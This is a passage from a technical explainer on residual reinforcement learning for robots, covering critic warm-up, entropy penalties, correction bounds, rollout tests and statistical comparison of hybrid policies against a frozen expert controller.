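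The network should start by outputting zero only if the program adds its output to the expert's action. If the program takes a weighted average of the two, an output of zero pulls every action toward zero, so the network should first learn to copy the expert. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* uses this approach for a network that outputs the executed action directly. Before reinforcement learning, the network learns to reproduce the frozen policy's proposed actions by minimising the squared difference between them and its own outputs. A hand-written expert can generate as many of these examples as the network needs.

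### How an untrained critic ruins a good policy

An untrained critic has random weights, so it pushes the action in an arbitrary direction. For the cart in the wind, the best correction is −0.1 m. If the critic's output happens to slope upward, training pushes the correction toward +0.1 m, and the cart comes to rest 0.4 m from its target instead of 0.2 m. The direction is right half of the time with one action coordinate, but with seven it is right in every coordinate only once in 128 times.

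A nearly flat critic is no safer with Adam, the common optimiser that Silver and colleagues used. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so tiny random slopes produce steps as large as meaningful slopes do. At their learning rate of 0.001, a hundred updates in the same direction move the constant part of the correction by about 0.1, and changes to the other weights add to that.

Yuan and colleagues showed how a randomly initialised critic can damage a working policy. They used one to train a Behavior Transformer that could already pick up a cube and stack it on another, updating the policy itself rather than a residual. After 100 updates, the robot still grasped the cube but failed to place it precisely. After 200, it struggled to grasp the cube. A residual would follow the same misleading gradients. When rewards are sparse, the policy may never recover, because once it stops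 succeeding, new episodes contain no rewards for the critic to learn from.

Silver and colleagues saw a milder version. The success rate of their hybrids dropped early in training, then quickly recovered and passed the expert's. They attributed the drop to the critic, although they had first trained it alone, with the policy fixed, until its loss fell below 1.0 (a "burn-in"). Lowering this threshold made the drop smaller but had little effect on the time to reach full performance.

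The threshold may have been too easy to pass. If a new critic predicts about zero everywhere, its error on each transition is about equal to the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, the mean squared error is then the share of transitions that earned a reward, which can't exceed 1. The critic therefore meets the threshold before it has learned anything.

Random corrections alone can also cause an early drop in performance. In *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026), simulated hybrids initially performed worse than their frozen base policy because the untrained residual added noise to its actions. Testing the hybrid with its randomness switched off shows whether noise or training updates caused the drop. If the hybrid then performs as well as the expert, the noise was the cause; otherwise, the updates have already done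 harm.

### Collecting experience with the expert alone

The most detailed study of this stage is *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (February 2026), which introduces a method called DAWN. All its base policies were frozen networks trained by imitation, and its learning algorithm was SAC with bounded corrections. The main experiments used eight random seeds on each of three simulated tasks: inserting a peg into the side of a box, turning a faucet and pushing a swivel chair.

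Before any training, the base policy acts alone and its transitions go into the replay buffer. Without this *warm-up data*, peg insertion failed entirely and the other two tasks took much longer to learn. The DAWN team tried amounts up to 40,000 transitions and settled on 20,000. To find out why the data helped, they measured the critic's *grounding error* on separate episodes of the base policy:

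`grounding error = | Q(s, base action) - discounted return that followed |`

This error fell quickly and stayed low with warm-up data, but without it the error fell briefly and then grew. The critic must accurately estimate the base policy's performance before it can evaluate whether a correction improves on it.

Grounding error is also a better test of readiness than the loss Silver and colleagues monitored. That loss compares the critic's estimate with a target built from its own estimate for the next state, so it can be low even when both estimates are wrong. Grounding error compares the critic's estimate with the rewards the policy received. When the policy is a script, measuring this error takes a few dozen episodes and no training.

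In DAWN, exploration during the warm-up did not help, although it shows the critic a wider range of actions. Peg insertion performance collapsed when Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was added to the base actions. DAWN also tested a random offset held constant for a whole episode, because fast, independent noise may mostly cancel out in the robot's movements. Peg insertion still failed. When half of the episodes had no offset, performance recovered, but it was no better than with the base policy alone. Both kinds of noise lower the success rate in a precise task, which leaves the critic with fewer examples of success.

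Ankile and colleagues add noise to the base policy during warm-up, but half of every training batch comes from successful human demonstrations, so the critic has examples of success even if all the noisy episodes fail.

The lack of variation in a deterministic script's actions does not seem to be a serious problem, though a script might need the noise more than a diffusion policy does. The script always takes the same action in a given state, so its episodes contain no direct evidence of how the value changes with the action, and the critic has to learn that from the first corrections. However, DAWN also learned quickly on four simulated hand tasks with Behavior Transformers as the base policies, which are also deterministic.

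#### How much data, and which episodes

For a weak script, the number of successes is a better guide to warm-up length than the number of transitions. Silver and colleagues' noisy hook task has 100 steps per episode, so 20,000 transitions make 200 episodes. The script succeeds in 15% of them, or about 30. A script that succeeded in 1% would supply only about two successes, so a longer warm-up would be sensible.

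Another option is to train on the successes more often. The base policies in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* sometimes succeed in only 2% to 5% of episodes, so the method keeps successful episodes in a second buffer and samples heavily from it to train the critic. This can make the critic overestimate the value of actions whose outcomes depend on chance. If an action works half of the time, the critic will train on more of its successes than its failures.

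The buffer should contain failures too. Yuan and colleagues pretrained a critic with Cal-QL, an established offline method, using only successful demonstrations, but this did little for later training. The critic learned much faster when they added unsuccessful episodes, as Cal-QL's inventors had. An imperfect script produces both kinds of episode without extra effort. On a real mobile robot, *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026) started from 500 to 600 transitions, all from successful episodes of a frozen base policy, with a person taking over when needed. That keeps the warm-up short, but the critic must then learn about failure during training.

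### Whether to train the critic first

Once the buffer is full, the critic can train alone for a while or start together with the network. Yoneda and colleagues, like Silver and colleagues, trained the critic first, holding the network's correction at zero for a million time steps. *ADEPT* (2026), which fine-tunes a complete policy for dexterous robots instead of adding a residual, freezes the policy for 20 epochs so that the critic can train first.

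The DAWN team found the opposite. They gave the critic 10,000 updates on the warm-up data before the residual network started to learn. This never sped up learning and often slowed it down. Four times as much data and four times as many updates did not help either.

#### What the entropy term does

The studies used different algorithms, and the difference explains most of the conflict. SAC pays a policy for staying random, and this payment is part of the critic's target:

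`target = r + γ · [ Q(s′, a′) - α · log π(a′ | s′) ]`

Here π(a′ | s′) is the probability density of the next action under the policy, and α sets how strongly randomness is rewarded. If the policy spreads its actions widely, the density is low, its logarithm is negative, and the term is a bonus. If the policy is nearly deterministic, the density is very high and the term becomes a large penalty. A residual that starts at zero with hardly any noise is nearly deterministic by design, so it incurs this penalty.

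For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average log-density per coordinate is

`average of log π = -log(σ) - 1.42`

Suppose σ is 0.001, which gives 5.5 per coordinate. The base policy for peg insertion commits to four actions of seven coordinates at a time, so the residual outputs 28 numbers and the total is 154. With the DAWN experiments' initial α of 0.01, the penalty is about 1.5 per decision. The task reward is −1 per decision until the robot succeeds. With γ = 0.97, the true returns lie between about −33 and 0, while the future penalties in a long episode add up to about −50, so the critic would learn mainly about the penalty.

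The value of σ in this example is an assumption, but DAWN measured the same effect. During critic-only training, the entropy term was much larger than the reward, and the critic's estimates fell far below the returns that the base policy earned. The network uses only the critic's slope with respect to the action, so a constant error would do no harm. But the total penalty depends on how many steps remain, and small errors in fitting such a large total can hide the effect of a small correction.

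Automatic tuning makes the problem worse. Most SAC implementations raise α whenever the policy is less random than a target level. A frozen network can't become more random, so α keeps rising. The DAWN team saw this happen even when α started at 0.01. Yuan and colleagues had seen the same explosion when they fine-tuned whole policies with SAC. They then held α fixed during the critic-only phase and released it afterwards, but three of six runs still blew up.

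When the critic and the network train together, the network can shrink the penalty by making its corrections more random. This is probably why the same narrow starting point does no lasting damage in that case. In a critic-only phase, the critic spends thousands of updates learning a penalty that will soon be out of date.

The DAWN team also tried removing the entropy term during the critic-only phase. This kept the critic's estimates close to the true returns, but the hybrid learned no faster. They attribute this to SAC restoring the term afterwards, which means the critic has prepared for a different objective. That is plausible, but they did not test an algorithm that omits the term throughout. The warm-up data may also have already provided most of the benefit.

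#### What follows for other algorithms

DDPG and TD3 have no entropy term in the critic's target. PPO implementations often include an entropy bonus, but usually in the policy's loss rather than the value target. The collapse that the DAWN team observed therefore can't occur in these algorithms. *ADEPT* keeps the policy's standard deviation low, at about 0.14, during its critic-only phase so that the critic learns from actions close to the original policy's.

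There is little evidence that training the critic first helps. Silver and colleagues found that a stricter burn-in reduced the drop in performance but saved little or no time. Yoneda and colleagues did not report a run without burn-in. *EVPO* (2026) did make that comparison, but for language models playing two grid-based puzzle games, where 200 critic-only steps improved PPO on both.

The case for a critic-only phase is strongest with PPO. Because PPO is on-policy, it can't learn from a buffer of the script's episodes, so a critic-only phase is the most direct way to teach its critic how well the script performs. With DDPG or TD3, a short critic-only phase after the warm-up is a sensible precaution, particularly on a physical machine that an early drop in performance could damage. Ankile and colleagues use a gentler version, updating the critic two to eight times for each update of the network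 throughout training. With SAC and a nearly deterministic residual, it is better to fill the buffer first and then train the critic and the network together.

Verghese and Atkeson did train a SAC critic for 10,000 iterations on ten demonstrations before their robot began to practise, but their residual did not start out nearly deterministic, so it should have avoided the large penalty. After 100 episodes on the robot, success rates on three household tasks had risen from 40–45% to 57–77%. They did not test how much of this improvement came from pretraining the critic.

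### Helping the critic detect small corrections

Limiting the correction creates a new problem for the critic, which receives the sum of the base action and the correction. The base action accounts for nearly all of that sum. If the standard deviation is 0.5 for the base actions and 0.06 for the corrections, the corrections make up about 1.4% of the variance in the critic's action input, so a critic can fit most of its data while ignoring them. The DAWN team call this the *scale mismatch*. In peg insertion, the critic's average estimate rose from about −26 to −16 during training, but at any one time the correction changed it by only about 0.3 to 0.5.

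Their remedy is *layer normalisation*, which rescales the activations x inside each layer of the critic:

`output = gain · (x - mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + offset`

Layer normalisation in the critic uses the mean and standard deviation over the units of a layer, and the critic learns a gain and an offset for each unit. This roughly doubled the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the correction, and all three tasks took less time to learn. Normalising the residual network as well brought no benefit, and neither did using critics that predict the whole distribution of returns instead of the average.

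Normalising the critic clearly helps, but the explanation is less certain. Without normalisation, peg insertion failed almost completely at every bound the DAWN team tried, from 0.05 to 0.4. Since making the correction eight times larger didn't help, this suggests that its small size wasn't the whole problem, though larger corrections may have caused new failures that cancelled the gain. Ankile et al. and Verghese and Atkeson give another reason, which is that normalisation keeps the critic from assigning very high values to actions it has no data on. Normalised activations have a fixed overall size, so the estimate can't keep growing as an action moves away from the data. Either reason would apply to a critic trained on top of a script.

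#### How much faster DAWN learns

DAWN adds only the 20,000 warm-up transitions and the normalised critic to SAC. The DAWN team compared it with Policy Decorator, using the same frozen base policies and bounds as Yuan and colleagues. They ran eight experiments with diffusion policies as the base, on robot arms and a simulated hand, and two of these used camera images as input. Overall, DAWN reached high success rates about five times as fast as Policy Decorator, and on peg insertion it reached 90% about six times as fast. Leaving out either the warm-up data or the normalisation slowed learning substantially.

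The final success rates were similar, so the gain is in training time rather than final performance. All the experiments used learned base policies in simulation. The two problems DAWN addresses should also arise when the base policy is a script, because a new critic has not yet learned to estimate the script's returns, and small corrections are just as hard to detect on top of its commands. The speed-up could be quite different, though, especially if the script needs large corrections.

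### Limiting the corrections and phasing them in

The residual bound keeps random corrections early in training from cutting off the rewards. Yuan and colleagues also report that without a bound, the corrections often grew larger than the base actions and destroyed the behaviour they were supposed to refine. On the real mobile robot in *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance*, a bound of 0.3 worked for all three tasks, while bounds that were too large made SAC unstable.

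Policy Decorator adds a schedule to the bound. At each decision during training, the program adds the correction with probability ε and otherwise uses the base action alone:

`ε = min(step / H, 1)`

The number H sets how long the transition takes. When ε is 0.05, an episode of 50 decisions has two or three corrections on average, usually far apart. A base policy that reacts to its surroundings can often recover from a single bad correction, so the robot keeps succeeding while the critic learns what corrections do. By step H, the correction applies at every decision.

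Yuan and colleagues found that training could fail completely if H was too small, while a large H was safe but slow. The values they chose vary enormously:

| Task | H with a Behavior Transformer | H with a diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 8 million | 30,000 |
| Push a chair | 4 million | 300,000 |
| Turn a faucet | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Reorient a pen with a robot hand | 100,000 | 100,000 |

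The Behavior Transformer for peg insertion succeeded in only 15% of episodes and needed a larger bound than the diffusion policy, so a long transition makes sense for it. But a schedule of 8 million steps is rarely practical on a physical robot, which would need more than nine days to complete it at ten steps per second.

The DAWN team argue that a better critic makes the schedule unnecessary. Without a schedule, DAWN learned faster on three tasks than Policy Decorator did with a tuned one. They also suggest that a schedule could do harm because it keeps changing how the program collects data, but they did not test this by running DAWN with a schedule. On a machine that can break, introducing the corrections slowly may be worthwhile even if learning takes somewhat longer.

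Performance can still drop early in training despite the bound and the schedule. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) tested Policy Decorator on two other simulated tasks, Can and Square. On Can, the hybrid recovered to its base policy's performance and improved on it modestly. On Square, which is harder, it needed much more interaction just to recover to that level.

### Comparing the hybrid with the expert during training

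The expert never changes, so its success rate from the audit remains the standard throughout training. The hybrid needs retesting at regular intervals, with exploration noise switched off. Yuan and colleagues ran 50 test episodes after every 50,000 steps. If the true success rate is 50%, a test of that size has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so a single result of 40% is weak evidence of a drop. In a simulator, running the expert and the hybrid from the same starting states makes the comparison more precise.

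Saving the best version found so far protects against a later collapse, but the test score used to select it will tend to be too high. If 20 saved versions all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on 50 episodes, the highest score will average about 63%. The chosen version therefore needs to be tested on new episodes before anyone concludes that it beats the expert.

The comparison should measure success at the real task, not just the training reward. Verghese and Atkeson also trained their robot with an older reward model that estimates from camera images how close the robot is to finishing. The robot received partial reward when it missed a microwave's handle but made the pulling movement. After training, it opened the microwave in 23% of attempts, compared with 45% for the base policy alone. Even a critic that predicts such a reward accurately will lead the network away from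 what the expert could do. If the success rate stays below the expert's, the designer can restore the expert's behaviour by setting the correction back to zero while looking for the fault.

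## Why the network may fail to improve on the expert

Training can go smoothly and still leave the hybrid no better than its expert. The expert may already be close to the best possible policy, or the hybrid may be unable to take the better actions. The expert may be undoing the network's corrections, or exploration may never have produced an episode worth learning from. The hybrid may have improved by less than the test could detect. These causes need different remedies, and a designer can tell most of them apart without training the network further.

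### Does a better policy exist?

The *expert advantage* of an action is the return from taking it once and then following the expert, minus the return from following the expert throughout:

`A(s, a) = Q_expert(s, a) - V_expert(s)`

A theorem called the *performance difference lemma* connects these single changes to the return of an entirely different policy. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for rescaled returns, and Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, derives it for ordinary ones:

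`return(new) - return(expert) = 1/(1 - γ) · average of A(s, a)`

The average covers the states the new policy visits and the actions it takes, with less weight on later steps. The lemma holds because, if the new policy hands control back to the expert partway through an episode, each action it takes before the handover changes the expected return by that action's expert advantage. The total difference is therefore the discounted sum of the advantages along the new policy's path.

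In the example of the cart in the wind, suppose the reward is minus the distance to the target after each movement, with γ = 0.99. The cart rests 0.2 m from the target. A single correction of −0.1 m brings it to 0.1 m, and the wind then pushes it back to 0.15 m, 0.175 m and so on, for a total discounted gain of 0.198. The advantage of the correction is the same at every later point on the corrected cart's path, so making it at every step gains 100 times as much, or 19.8.

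Small errors add up in the same way. If the network's actions are on average 0.01 worse than the expert's, the hybrid's return falls by 0.01/(1 − 0.99), or 1.0. In an episode of 50 steps, the discount weights add up to only 39.5, so the loss is about 0.4, which is still a large part of a task's single reward of 1. Kakade and Langford also cite a worst-case bound, by which a policy that always takes the action the critic rates highest can lose up to 1.98 if the critic's value estimates are off by at most 0.01.

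The lemma also implies that a policy can beat the expert only if it takes an action with a positive expert advantage in some state.

#### The rollout test

If a simulator can save and restore states, a program can search for such actions directly. The program restores a state, takes a different action once, and lets the expert finish the episode. It repeats this many times and compares the average return with that of the expert's own action. In a deterministic simulator, one run per action is enough.

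*On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 1996) used these *rollouts* to choose moves in backgammon. The base players ranged from random play to TD-Gammon, a strong trained network. None was hand-written, but the method needs only the base player's moves. One weak network lost to TD-Gammon by 0.65 points per game on its own and by 0.02 with rollouts. Rollouts reduced the average loss per move by a factor of 2.5 for the random player and by 3.2 to 3.9 for three simple networks. The factor for TD-Gammon was up to 6.6, but this is probably inflated because TD-Gammon also supplied the scores used for grading.

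*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the theory to work by Bertsekas and others in the 1990s. It explains the large gains by showing that a round of rollouts amounts to one step of Newton's method, a fast way of solving equations. *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states that choosing the action with the best rollout estimate in every state never does worse than the base policy, provided the estimates are exact.

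According to *Nonmyopic Global Optimisation via Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2024), the guarantee requires perfect knowledge of how the environment responds, so an advantage found in a poor simulator may not exist on the robot. *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm* (2020) notes that rollouts can also do worse than the base heuristic if that heuristic plans inconsistently. For example, a planner might find a good path from one state, then a worse one after taking the first step along it. A script that is a fixed function of the state does not have this problem, provided the simulation calls it again at every step.

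The number of rollouts needed to detect an advantage depends on its size. If about half of the episodes succeed, 200 rollouts per action can detect a difference of 0.1 in success rate, but a difference of 0.01 takes about 20,000. A typical backgammon position has about 20 legal moves, and the candidates often differ by about 0.01 points. Tesauro and Galperin needed about a million decisions by the base player to choose one move, even after dropping moves that were clearly worse than the best one or practically equal to it.

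A robot has infinitely many alternatives to the expert's action, but testing a few is enough to start with. Changing one coordinate at a time, up or down by the residual bound, gives 14 alternatives for an arm with seven joints. If some of them clearly beat the expert's action and the trained hybrid still doesn't use them, the next step is to check the critic's estimates for those actions, since these estimates can miss the effect of small corrections.

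#### Looking beyond the expert's usual states

An expert may be suboptimal even if no action has a positive advantage in the states it visits. The performance difference lemma averages the expert's advantages over the states that the *new* policy visits, and the expert may rarely or never reach some of those states. Kakade and Langford call this a *measure mismatch*.

Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.05 over the expert's policy in a region where the expert spends 0.1% of its time. Over a horizon of 100 steps, taking that action whenever the expert reaches the region adds only about 100 · 0.001 · 0.05 = 0.005 to the return. A policy that spends 20% of its time in the region could gain 1.0, minus whatever it loses on the way there. A network that starts from the expert's behaviour learns mostly from the smaller gain.

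The remedy is to start some rollouts and training episodes in other states. Kakade and Langford's algorithm restarts from a broad spread of states, and they suggest choosing these using prior knowledge of where a good policy would go. The algorithm stops when the average advantage still available falls below a chosen tolerance. The same stopping rule is sensible for a hybrid. If rollouts from a wide range of states show no worthwhile improvement, more training is unlikely to help, and the expert can stay as it is.

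### Can the hybrid reach the better action?

The *reachable set* contains every action the hybrid can produce in a given state. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, the expert outputs 0.5, the best action is 0.9, and the loss is the squared distance from the best action.

| Design | Reachable set | Closest action to 0.9 | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| Bounded sum, b = 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
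| Average, w = 0.75 | 0.125 to 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.076 |
| Sum without a bound | −1 to 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

However well the network learns, the bounded hybrid still has more than half of the expert's loss, and the averaged hybrid has nearly half. Reaching an action of 0.9 requires a bound of at least 0.4 or an expert weight of at most 0.2. The averaged hybrid can also lower the expert's action much further than it can raise it, because the network's output can't exceed 1.

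When the limit b on the correction is too tight, the correction typically stays near it, for example above 95% of b in most of the states where the expert fails. This alone is weak evidence, because a badly trained critic can also push corrections to the limit, as happened with TD3 in Schoettler and colleagues' plug experiments. Rollouts with corrections of b and 2b help distinguish the two causes. The limit is too tight if the return keeps rising as the correction grows past b, and the critic is wrong if the return starts to fall before the correction reaches b.

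When moves are discrete, it helps to count how often the network changes the executed move, because a logit bonus may almost never change it.

### When the better strategy is a different one

Training may not find a better action even when the bound on the correction is wide enough to allow it. Suppose a script moves a gripper past the left side of a post and earns a return of 0.80. Passing on the right would earn 0.90 but needs a sideways correction of 0.5. Every correction between 0.1 and 0.4 drives the gripper into the post and earns nothing.

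The gripper can't reach the route on the right with b = 0.1. It can with b = 0.6, but small corrections to the right lower the return, so the critic's slope near zero steers the network back toward the script's route. Random exploration rarely produces a large enough correction. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a correction above 0.5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws, and the gripper may need to hold it for several steps.

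Rollouts along the script's route will not reveal the alternative route to the right of the post either, because a single step to the right followed by the script ends at the post or back on the left. Actions have a positive advantage only once the gripper is already well to the right, where the script never goes. A more informative test is to write the first few steps of the alternative by hand and let the script finish. If that earns more reward than the script alone, the second route can become another script, with a gate to choose between the two, or some training episodes can start on it.

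#### Two comparisons with other methods

Two studies from 2026 compared residuals with *steering*, another way to improve a frozen diffusion policy. Steering trains a network to choose the noise, normally random, that the policy turns into an action. The resulting action is always one the frozen policy could have produced, but it may be very different from the usual one.

In *EXPERTGEN*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) had a language model write scripts for eight simulated tasks and trained a diffusion policy on 1,000 demonstrations of each. They then froze this policy and improved on it with either a residual limited to 0.02 or steering. Both methods used the same training algorithm and a reward only for success. Steering did better than the residual on all eight tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for five of them, each over 1,024 episodes.

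| Task | Script | Frozen diffusion policy | With residual | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a peach | 60.9 | 28.5 | 75.9 | 99.3 |
| Push a pear to the centre | 18.0 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 83.3 |
| Stack a banana on a can | 26.6 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Put an object in a closed drawer | 9.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 80.7 |
| Place a strawberry in a bowl | 43.0 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 52.1 |

The tight limit could explain the small gain on the pear task, but not the drop from 16.3% to zero on the stacking task. A correction of zero would have kept the base policy's success rate there, so training must have done damage as well. Xu and colleagues report that larger corrections lowered the initial success rate and made learning unstable. However, they list one limit for all eight tasks, while Yuan and colleagues needed limits from 0.03 to 0.3 for different tasks. Steering also depended on the algorithm, as an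 earlier version trained with SAC reached only 1% to 7% success on the last three tasks.

A deterministic script has no noise to steer, so Xu and colleagues first train a diffusion policy on the script's episodes. In tests on four tasks, 200 demonstrations worked about as well as 1,000. The diffusion policy can perform worse than the script, as it did on the last three tasks in the table. Steering can only find behaviour that the diffusion policy can produce, so varied demonstrations matter more than perfect ones.

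Residuals did much better in Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026), *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*. On a lifting task, a residual raised a frozen diffusion policy from 14% to 100%, while steering reached 78%. In a simulated kitchen, the residual raised it from 0% to 100%. Steering did better on an obstacle-avoidance task and a walking task, but only by 100% to 98%. For the lifting and obstacle tasks, Longhini and colleagues provided dense or intermediate rewards, which give credit for partial improvement. This probably accounts for much of the contrast with Xu and colleagues' results.

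The residuals preserved less variety than steering did. The original policy for the obstacle task could follow 20 of 24 possible routes with at least 80% success, but the residual hybrid kept only one and ordinary steering kept two. An extra reward for keeping behaviours distinct raised these numbers to about seven for the hybrid and ten for steering. A deterministic script has little variety to lose, but the collapse shows how strongly training favours refining one strategy over keeping or finding others.

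### When the expert cancels the correction

A feedback controller acts against anything that moves the system away from its target, including the network's corrections. Suppose the proportional controller has a gain of 0.5 and the residual is bounded at 0.1 m. The controller moves a gripper to the hole position given in the script, but the hole is actually 0.3 m to the right of it.

If the network outputs its largest correction at every step, it moves the gripper just as the steady wind moved the cart. The gripper stops where the controller's command to go back is as large as the correction, so the farthest resting point is

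`largest shift = b / k = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 m`

and the hole stays out of reach. Without the controller's resistance, three corrections would have been enough.

The gripper can reach the hole only if the bound on the network's correction is at least 0.15 m or the controller's gain is at most 0.33. Neither works if the controller also has an integral term, which accumulates past error. That term cancels a steady correction from the network just as it cancels the effect of a steady wind, so the gripper drifts back to the script's target.

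To test whether the expert cancels the network's corrections, the designer can turn off learning, apply a constant correction, and record both the position and the expert's command. If the position settles while the command grows in the direction opposite to the correction, the expert is cancelling it. Cancellation can also keep improvements from showing up in the rollout test, because the expert quickly undoes a single changed action. Holding the trial action for several steps makes its effect easier to measure.

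#### Changing what the controller receives

A hand-written controller can resist the network's corrections. In *Residual Feedback Learning for Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks with Uncertainty*, Ranjbar, Vien and colleagues (2021) studied the task of putting a 25 mm peg into a 25.8 mm hole with an uncertain position and tilt. Their expert was a hand-written sequence of stages with a controller that ran 1,000 times per second. The network updated its output only 40 times per second, so the controller had 25 steps to resist each correction. They trained networks to change the controller's inputs. For example, subtracting 0.3 m from the position reading makes the controller itself drive the gripper to the hole.

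In simulation, the network first added torques to the joints while the peg moved toward the hole, and then the controller ran alone for 0, 50 or 100 milliseconds. The longer the controller ran alone, the lower the success rate. Networks that changed the measured joint positions avoided this conflict with the controller. They also passed a check in the script that stopped the attempt if the arm seemed to have missed its target.

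Ranjbar and colleagues tested uncertainty in the hole's position and tilt, separately and together. Changing the controller's inputs worked better when the position was uncertain, because the peg had to travel. Adding torques worked better when the tilt was uncertain, because a jammed peg needs quick, jerky movements and the controller smooths its response to its inputs. When both position and tilt were uncertain, a network that changed the inputs and added torques performed best. The simulated results average 40 training runs. On a real arm, the combined design succeeded in 92% of 25 trials after 12 hours of training, but the researchers did not test the other designs on hardware.

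If the network alters the controller's inputs, the controller will apply any limits on where the arm may go to the false position. Safety checks should therefore use the original readings. If the controller takes its target as a parameter, the network can shift the target instead, which has the same effect on a proportional controller and leaves the measurements unchanged.

### When exploration finds nothing to learn from

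An action better than the expert's may be available to the hybrid but never appear in the training data. The simplest check is to collect the starting states from which the expert fails and count how often the hybrid succeeds from them while exploring. If it never succeeds, the critic has no examples of success from those states to learn from. If it sometimes succeeds but its average performance doesn't improve, the problem is more likely in the critic or the updates.

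A person can supply the missing examples. Two studies from 2026 tried this on real robot arms, both with frozen learned base policies. In the system of Iavorskaia and colleagues, a person takes over completely when the robot is about to fail. The network's training target for that moment is the correction that would have produced the person's action:

`target correction = human action - base action`

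A script could take the place of the learned policy here, since the formula needs only the action that the base would have taken.

On five insertion and cable tasks, hybrids trained with the residual method of Ankile and colleagues, without human help, succeeded in 0% to 4% of attempts, although their base policies alone had succeeded in 60% to 92%. Hybrids trained with human corrections reached 88% to 100%, and their base policies had learned from a fifth as many demonstrations.

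The unaided method trained for only 20 or 45 minutes at seven actions per second, so it collected at most about 19,000 actions. The DAWN experiments recorded more than that before training began. The result is strong evidence that autonomous exploration can ruin a policy in a run this short, but it does not show what a longer run would achieve.

Taking over was not enough by itself. A simpler version also had human interventions, but it did not start the correction at zero, imitate the person directly or penalise the actions that led to a takeover. It finished at 0% to 24%. Iavorskaia and colleagues then removed one component at a time on the easier peg task:

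| Version | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 100% | 8 minutes |
| Correction does not start at zero | 100% | 16 minutes |
| No penalty before a takeover | 92% | Stopped at 30 minutes |
| No direct imitation of corrections | 20% | Stopped at 30 minutes |

Direct imitation probably matters most because it trains the network to copy the person's action from the start. Without it, the network doesn't learn to take that action until the critic has learned to value it above the network's own action.

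In *HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a person adds a correction to the base action instead of replacing it. On three tasks with an aviation plug, success rates rose from 50–80% to above 90% within 40 to 90 minutes. Human help also made training safer. During an hour of plugging practice, the robot made 2 emergency stops with help and 15 without.

In Liu and colleagues' design, the same scale factor limits the person's corrections and the network's, which suggests a test for other hybrids. If a person can rescue failed episodes within that limit, a better action exists and the hybrid can reach it. If even a skilled person can't, the bound, the strategy or the controller's resistance needs to be examined before training continues.

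A person may succeed by using information that the network lacks. In the plugging task, the gripper blocked the cameras' view of the socket. The hybrid reached 50% with images and position readings alone, and 93% when it also received force measurements. More exploration could not have replaced the missing sensor. In a simulator, researchers can test whether missing information is the cause by giving the network the true state of the objects for one training run. If performance then jumps, the remedy is a better sensor or a memory of past readings.

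### When the test is too small to tell

Suppose the expert succeeds in 80 of 100 episodes and the hybrid in 84 of another 100. The standard error of the difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, each measured over n episodes, is

`standard error = √[ (p₁ · (1 - p₁) + p₂ · (1 - p₂)) / n ]`

If the hybrid succeeds in 84% of 100 episodes and the expert in 80% of another 100, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −7 to +15 points, so the hybrid could easily be worse than the expert. With 2,000 episodes each, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and the interval runs from about 1.6 to 6.4 points, which is good evidence of an improvement.

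It is better to choose the number of episodes before the test. The following numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Expert's true rate | Hybrid's true rate | Episodes for each policy |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 6,000 |
| 80% | 84% | 1,440 |
| 80% | 90% | 200 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 |

At one minute per episode, comparing 80% with 84% would take 48 hours on a real robot. Testing both policies from the same starting states can shorten this considerably. If, in every 100 starting states, the hybrid wins 5 episodes that the expert loses and loses 1 that the expert wins, the difference is again four points, but about 290 starting states are enough to detect it. The episodes that the hybrid loses and the expert wins also show where the network has made the expert worse.

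More test episodes do not make up for too few training runs. Longhini and colleagues tested each trained policy on 1,024 episodes, which gives its success rate a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points. But when they fine-tuned a whole diffusion policy on the kitchen task, success averaged 56% over three training runs with a standard deviation of 41 points, so a single run could have made the method look much better or much worse than its average.

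An improvement in speed may also not show up in success rates. Iavorskaia and colleagues' hybrids took 5.5 seconds per successful episode, averaged over the five tasks, while the underlying policies alone took 7.7.

Grading single decisions often takes less computation than playing whole episodes. Tesauro and Galperin needed about 350 hours on a parallel computer to play 5,000 games with one rollout player. They then built a set of 800 positions in which TD-Gammon had already played out every legal move many times, and scored each player by how much value its choices lost. The scores agreed well with the results of full games. A hybrid can be graded the same way, using the states and returns saved from the rollout test. But because the expert finishes each episode in that test, the scores undervalue a network whose actions help only in combination.

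## How dependence on the expert limits generalisation

*Generalisation* is performance under conditions that training did not include, such as a new object or another road. Tests that resemble the training do not measure it, so a hybrid can beat its expert in every such test and still fail when conditions change. The expert can harm generalisation in four ways. It may ignore a variable that matters in the new conditions, or keep training close to its own path. Someone may edit the expert after the network has adjusted to it, or the expert may need sensors or computing time that the finished system lacks. But an expert can also help, because a hand-written rule may hold far outside the training conditions.

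### A variable that the expert leaves out

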